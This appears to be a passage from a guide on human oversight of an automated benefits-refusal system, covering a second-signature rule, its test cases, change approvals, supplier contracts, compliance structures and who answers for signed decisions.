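The operations manager prefers the first option because the second needs six reviewers each day instead of five. Ela chooses the second option because an unnecessary second reading takes 12 minutes, while skipping a necessary one may leave a family without money. To reduce the extra work, the document request letter will also include a question about who lives in the home, so fewer records will be out of date.

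The legal staff raise a point that no sample can settle: whether a child who spends half the week with the claimant counts. Ela decides that the child does, because a refusal takes money from that home too. She records both decisions:

> A refusal needs a second signature if the household record or anything else in the file shows that a child under 18 lives in the home for any part of the week. It also needs one if nobody has confirmed in the past six months who lives there. Ela decided this on 4 May after a sample of 200 refusals. The operations manager disagreed because the rule adds four hours of work a day. The rule is due for review on 4 August.

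The software can check the household record and its date by itself, but a caseworker has to mark the case if another document mentions a child. The note includes the operations manager's objection so that the August review can test whether the extra work was worth it. If Ela and Femi had disagreed about whether the condition could be built, the head of the office would have decided, so that the answer did not depend on who wrote the code.

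The sample helped because it gave the policy lead, the engineer and the legal staff the same cases to argue about. *Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making* (2026), a paper on AI regulatory sandboxes, discusses such shared materials as a way for different professions to negotiate a stable meaning. *AI LEGO* (2025), a study of teamwork in the early design of AI systems, notes that people have to keep working on shared documents so that they match practice. In the office, someone has to add an example whenever a case shows that the definition was incomplete.

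### Building and testing the rule

Femi puts the check in the recording service, so that it covers every route to the record. The service checks again just before it records a refusal, because a claimant may report a new baby after Ben has signed. Ela then writes the example cases:

| Household record | Other facts | Signatures | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One child, confirmed last month | None | Ben | Block |
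| One child, confirmed last month | None | Ben and Dev | Record |
| No children, confirmed last month | None | Ben | Record |
| No children, confirmed 14 months ago | None | Ben | Block |
| No children, confirmed last month | Caseworker has marked a school letter | Ben | Block |
| No children, confirmed last month | Claimant reports a baby after Ben signs | Ben | Block |
| Number of children blank | None | Ben | Block |

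The last case would have exposed the engineers' decision to read a blank as zero.

When caseworkers try the new screen, the software gives the right result every time, but the screen shows Dev that a case needs a second signature without showing why. He checks the income and signs, missing that the case reached him because nobody knew who lived in the home. Femi adds the reason to the screen. The office can also use files from the sample in training. The EDPS recommends showing staff examples of the system's failures, and cites research in which direct experience of failures during training reduced automation bias.

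Before release, Ela confirms that the results match the rule and Femi confirms that the tests have passed. The operations manager confirms that the rota includes ten hours a day for second signatures.

Three months later, the office reviews how often second officers disagreed, how many planted test cases they caught, and whether a new sample of refusals with one signature includes any families with children. An early success can fade, as may have happened in Michigan hospitals, where testing for *C. difficile* began to rise again after the introduction of a tick-box for the tests. The EDPS also recommends regular audits by outsiders. One such audit found that Spanish police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95 per cent of cases. Like an override rate, this figure is hard to interpret alone, so the auditors of a benefits office would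 also need to read case files.

### Who watches the system in use

Gaube and colleagues provide a form for recording who oversees a system once it is in use. For each group of overseers, such as caseworkers, engineers or compliance staff, the organisation writes down what they monitor, how they judge a risk, how they decide, and what action they may take. In the benefits office, Ben could reject a recommended refusal, Femi could restore an earlier version of the model, and Ela could stop the system from recommending refusals at all.

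Gaube and colleagues tried the form on four examples: hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. By using it on the hiring example, they found that two designated overseers might each leave a problem to the other. They also found that useful answers required people who knew the task, the technology and the governance rules. But they filled in the form themselves and did not measure whether organisations that use it catch more errors.

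### Changes after release

A change to the gate affects every later case, not just one as an override does, so it needs its own approval. Otherwise, a manager who isn't allowed to override the second-signature rule could get the same result by changing "six months" to "sixty". The person who requests a change should not also approve it.

| Change | Who approves it | What they need to see |
|---|---|---|
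| A threshold, such as the 14 days or the six months | Rule owner and legal staff | The example cases run again, and an estimate of how many decisions would change |
| Switching off a gate | Rule owner and lead engineer together | The reason, an end time, and a plan for waiting cases |
| A new version of the model | Rule owner and lead engineer together | The old and new versions compared on past claims |
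| The wording or layout of the review screen | Rule owner | A short test with caseworkers |

Engineers sometimes have to switch off a gate to repair it. While it is off, the office should hold refusals. If the office lets them through on one signature, about 50 a day will go out without a second reading, so the software should list them for someone to review afterwards. The software should also switch the gate back on automatically at the agreed time.

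A model update is easy to overlook because it changes no written rule. Suppose Femi runs 500 past claims through the old and new versions, and their recommendations differ on 20. Caseworkers read those 20 files and find that the new version is right in 12 and wrong in eight. The update seems to improve accuracy overall, but six of the eight new errors concern self-employed claimants. Ela can delay the update, or accept it and have a second officer read every refusal of a self-employed claimant.

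Public agencies may not be set up to catch such changes. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) interviewed six officials from six German agencies for *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*. Project teams consulted compliance units at particular moments, such as when a project started using new data or added a feature, and generally did not treat governance as ongoing after approval. An update that added no feature might never reach the compliance unit. Six interviews cannot show how common this is, and all six officials came from an AI course that Schmitz coordinated.

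### Software from a supplier

Many organisations buy their decision-support systems. The supplier may control the screens, the order of steps and the timing of updates, while the organisation still has to answer for its procedure. *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort, 2024) reports that seven of 17 interviewees named suppliers and procurement as a challenge. The problems included a lack of standard reports from suppliers and uncertainty about who is liable if an AI system does harm.

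The office is safest if it runs the recording service itself, because the supplier's product can then propose a refusal but cannot record one. The office should also design the gate to hold every outcome except those listed as needing no signature. If an update then renames "refuse" as "not eligible", the gate will hold these cases until someone has checked the new label, whereas a gate that looks for the word "refuse" would let them through.

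If the product writes directly to the official record, the office depends much more on its contract. The contract should require the supplier to:

- give notice of any change to the model, the labels or the workflow, and provide a test copy beforehand
- let the office delay an update or return to the previous version
- enforce the office's sign-off rules on every route to the record, including the supplier's own support accounts
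- provide logs that the office can link to each sign-off, and hand them over when the contract ends
- allow the office and its auditors to run planted test cases
- report known errors within a fixed time, and help to identify the cases they affected
- accept a stated share of the cost if a change it made without notice leads to wrong decisions

These terms come from reasoning about how gates fail, not from trials of contracts. A small office may not be able to get a large supplier to agree to all of them. Notice of changes and access to logs are probably the most important, because without them the office might not discover a failure. Payment terms also matter, because a supplier that earns a share of the savings from refusals, as the companies in Medicare's WISeR trial can, has little reason to make disagreement easy.

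### Where compliance staff should work

Some organisations send new systems to a central review board. Eight of the 17 people Hadley and colleagues interviewed in 2023 described such a board. Five of these boards could stop a project, and three could only advise. One interviewee in finance said that simple approvals were almost instant and complex ones took two weeks to a month. In one health organisation, the full process could take over a year.

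A board brings together different kinds of expertise and is under less pressure from project deadlines. But nearly all the interviewees found it hard to define success, and several boards just counted reviews or approvals, so the study cannot show that boards improve decisions. A board that can only advise may also have little effect. The EDPS gives the example of Ofqual, the English exams regulator, which used an algorithm to set grades in 2020. About 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator used the algorithm.

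Separate compliance units can cause problems even when they have plenty of power. Officials interviewed by Schmitz and colleagues described units that could veto projects, and often called the relationship with these units adversarial. Some project teams scaled back their plans before showing them to the unit. The officials saw this as a drawback, though some of the abandoned ideas may have deserved a veto.

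An organisation can instead place a compliance specialist inside the technical team. The specialist would hear about the outdated household records while the design was still easy to change, but may find it hard to block a release that the engineers they work with every day have spent months on. Deng and colleagues also found that such policy roles were often understaffed and had little job security. If the specialist is the only approver, decisions are quick and it is clear who made them, but Hadley and colleagues heard concerns about conflicts of interest, limited knowledge, and disruption when that person leaves.

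In a shared product team, policy staff, engineers and caseworkers are jointly responsible for the result. German officials who had worked in similar steering groups reported more successful projects and smoother governance. At the start-up that Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos studied, four participants wanted developers and the governance officer to decide and carry out the work together, two wanted to share only in carrying it out, and none wanted only to be informed. These answers are evidence of what staff prefer, and a shared team might still approve its own work too easily.

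Large organisations also have to decide how much to leave to local teams. Jafari Meimandi, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations*, studied a multinational with more than 50 business units. All the units were subject to the same AI principles, but they interpreted them differently, and accountability for risks was inconsistent. They propose a common minimum standard, with central advice and local implementation. The study covered only systems the company developed itself, so it does not show how this approach would work for purchased software.

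None of these studies compared how the arrangements affect decisions. For the benefits office, a shared team is probably the best way to build a rule, because the second-signature rule needed facts from policy, data and casework. Someone outside the team, such as the head of quality, should still audit the results and have the power to block high-risk changes.

### Who answers for a signed decision

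The researcher Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a passage that the EDPS quotes, Elish writes that a moral crumple zone protects the technological system "at the expense of the nearest human operator".

The EDPS describes a 2018 accident in Arizona in which an Uber self-driving car hit and killed a pedestrian. Investigators found that the safety driver had been watching a television show on her phone, and that Uber's design had not done enough to make sure she was supervising the car. The design failure is easy to overlook because a distracted driver is a simpler explanation than a poorly designed job.

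An approval gate can also make it easier to blame the person who signs, especially when it records signatures reliably. Suppose Ben has three minutes for each file and signs a wrongful refusal. The record shows his name, the time and the words "income above limit", but it may not show who cut the number of reviewers. The EDPS warns organisations against using overseers as a fallback when a system fails, and recommends investigating the tools, procedures and workload behind the error.

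Removing the signer's name could leave the claimant worse off. The caseworker could blame the software, the supplier could blame the office's settings, and the engineers could blame the policy staff. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues discuss this as the problem of "many hands", in which so many people contribute to a result that it is hard to hold anyone accountable. A named signer gives the claimant someone who can explain the decision and a reviewer someone to question.

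This is a good reason to name a signer, but it does not make the signer responsible for everything that went wrong. The office should answer to the claimant whatever the cause, since the claimant cannot know which team made the mistake. Inside the office, responsibility should depend on who could have prevented the error:

| What went wrong | Who should answer for it inside the office |
|---|---|
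| Ben had enough time and the payslip, but did not compare the figures | Ben |
| The rota allowed three minutes for each file | The operations manager |
| The agreed definition left out a child whom the rule should protect | Ela, as rule owner |
| The overnight import bypassed the gate | Femi, as lead engineer |
| The supplier changed a label, and the contract required no notice | The manager who approved the contract |

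An error may have several of these causes, and Ben can be at fault even if the rota was too tight. To judge this fairly, an investigator needs the staffing figures, the version of the rule and the release record as well as Ben's signature. The letter to the claimant can then name someone with the power to correct the decision, whether or not that person signed it.
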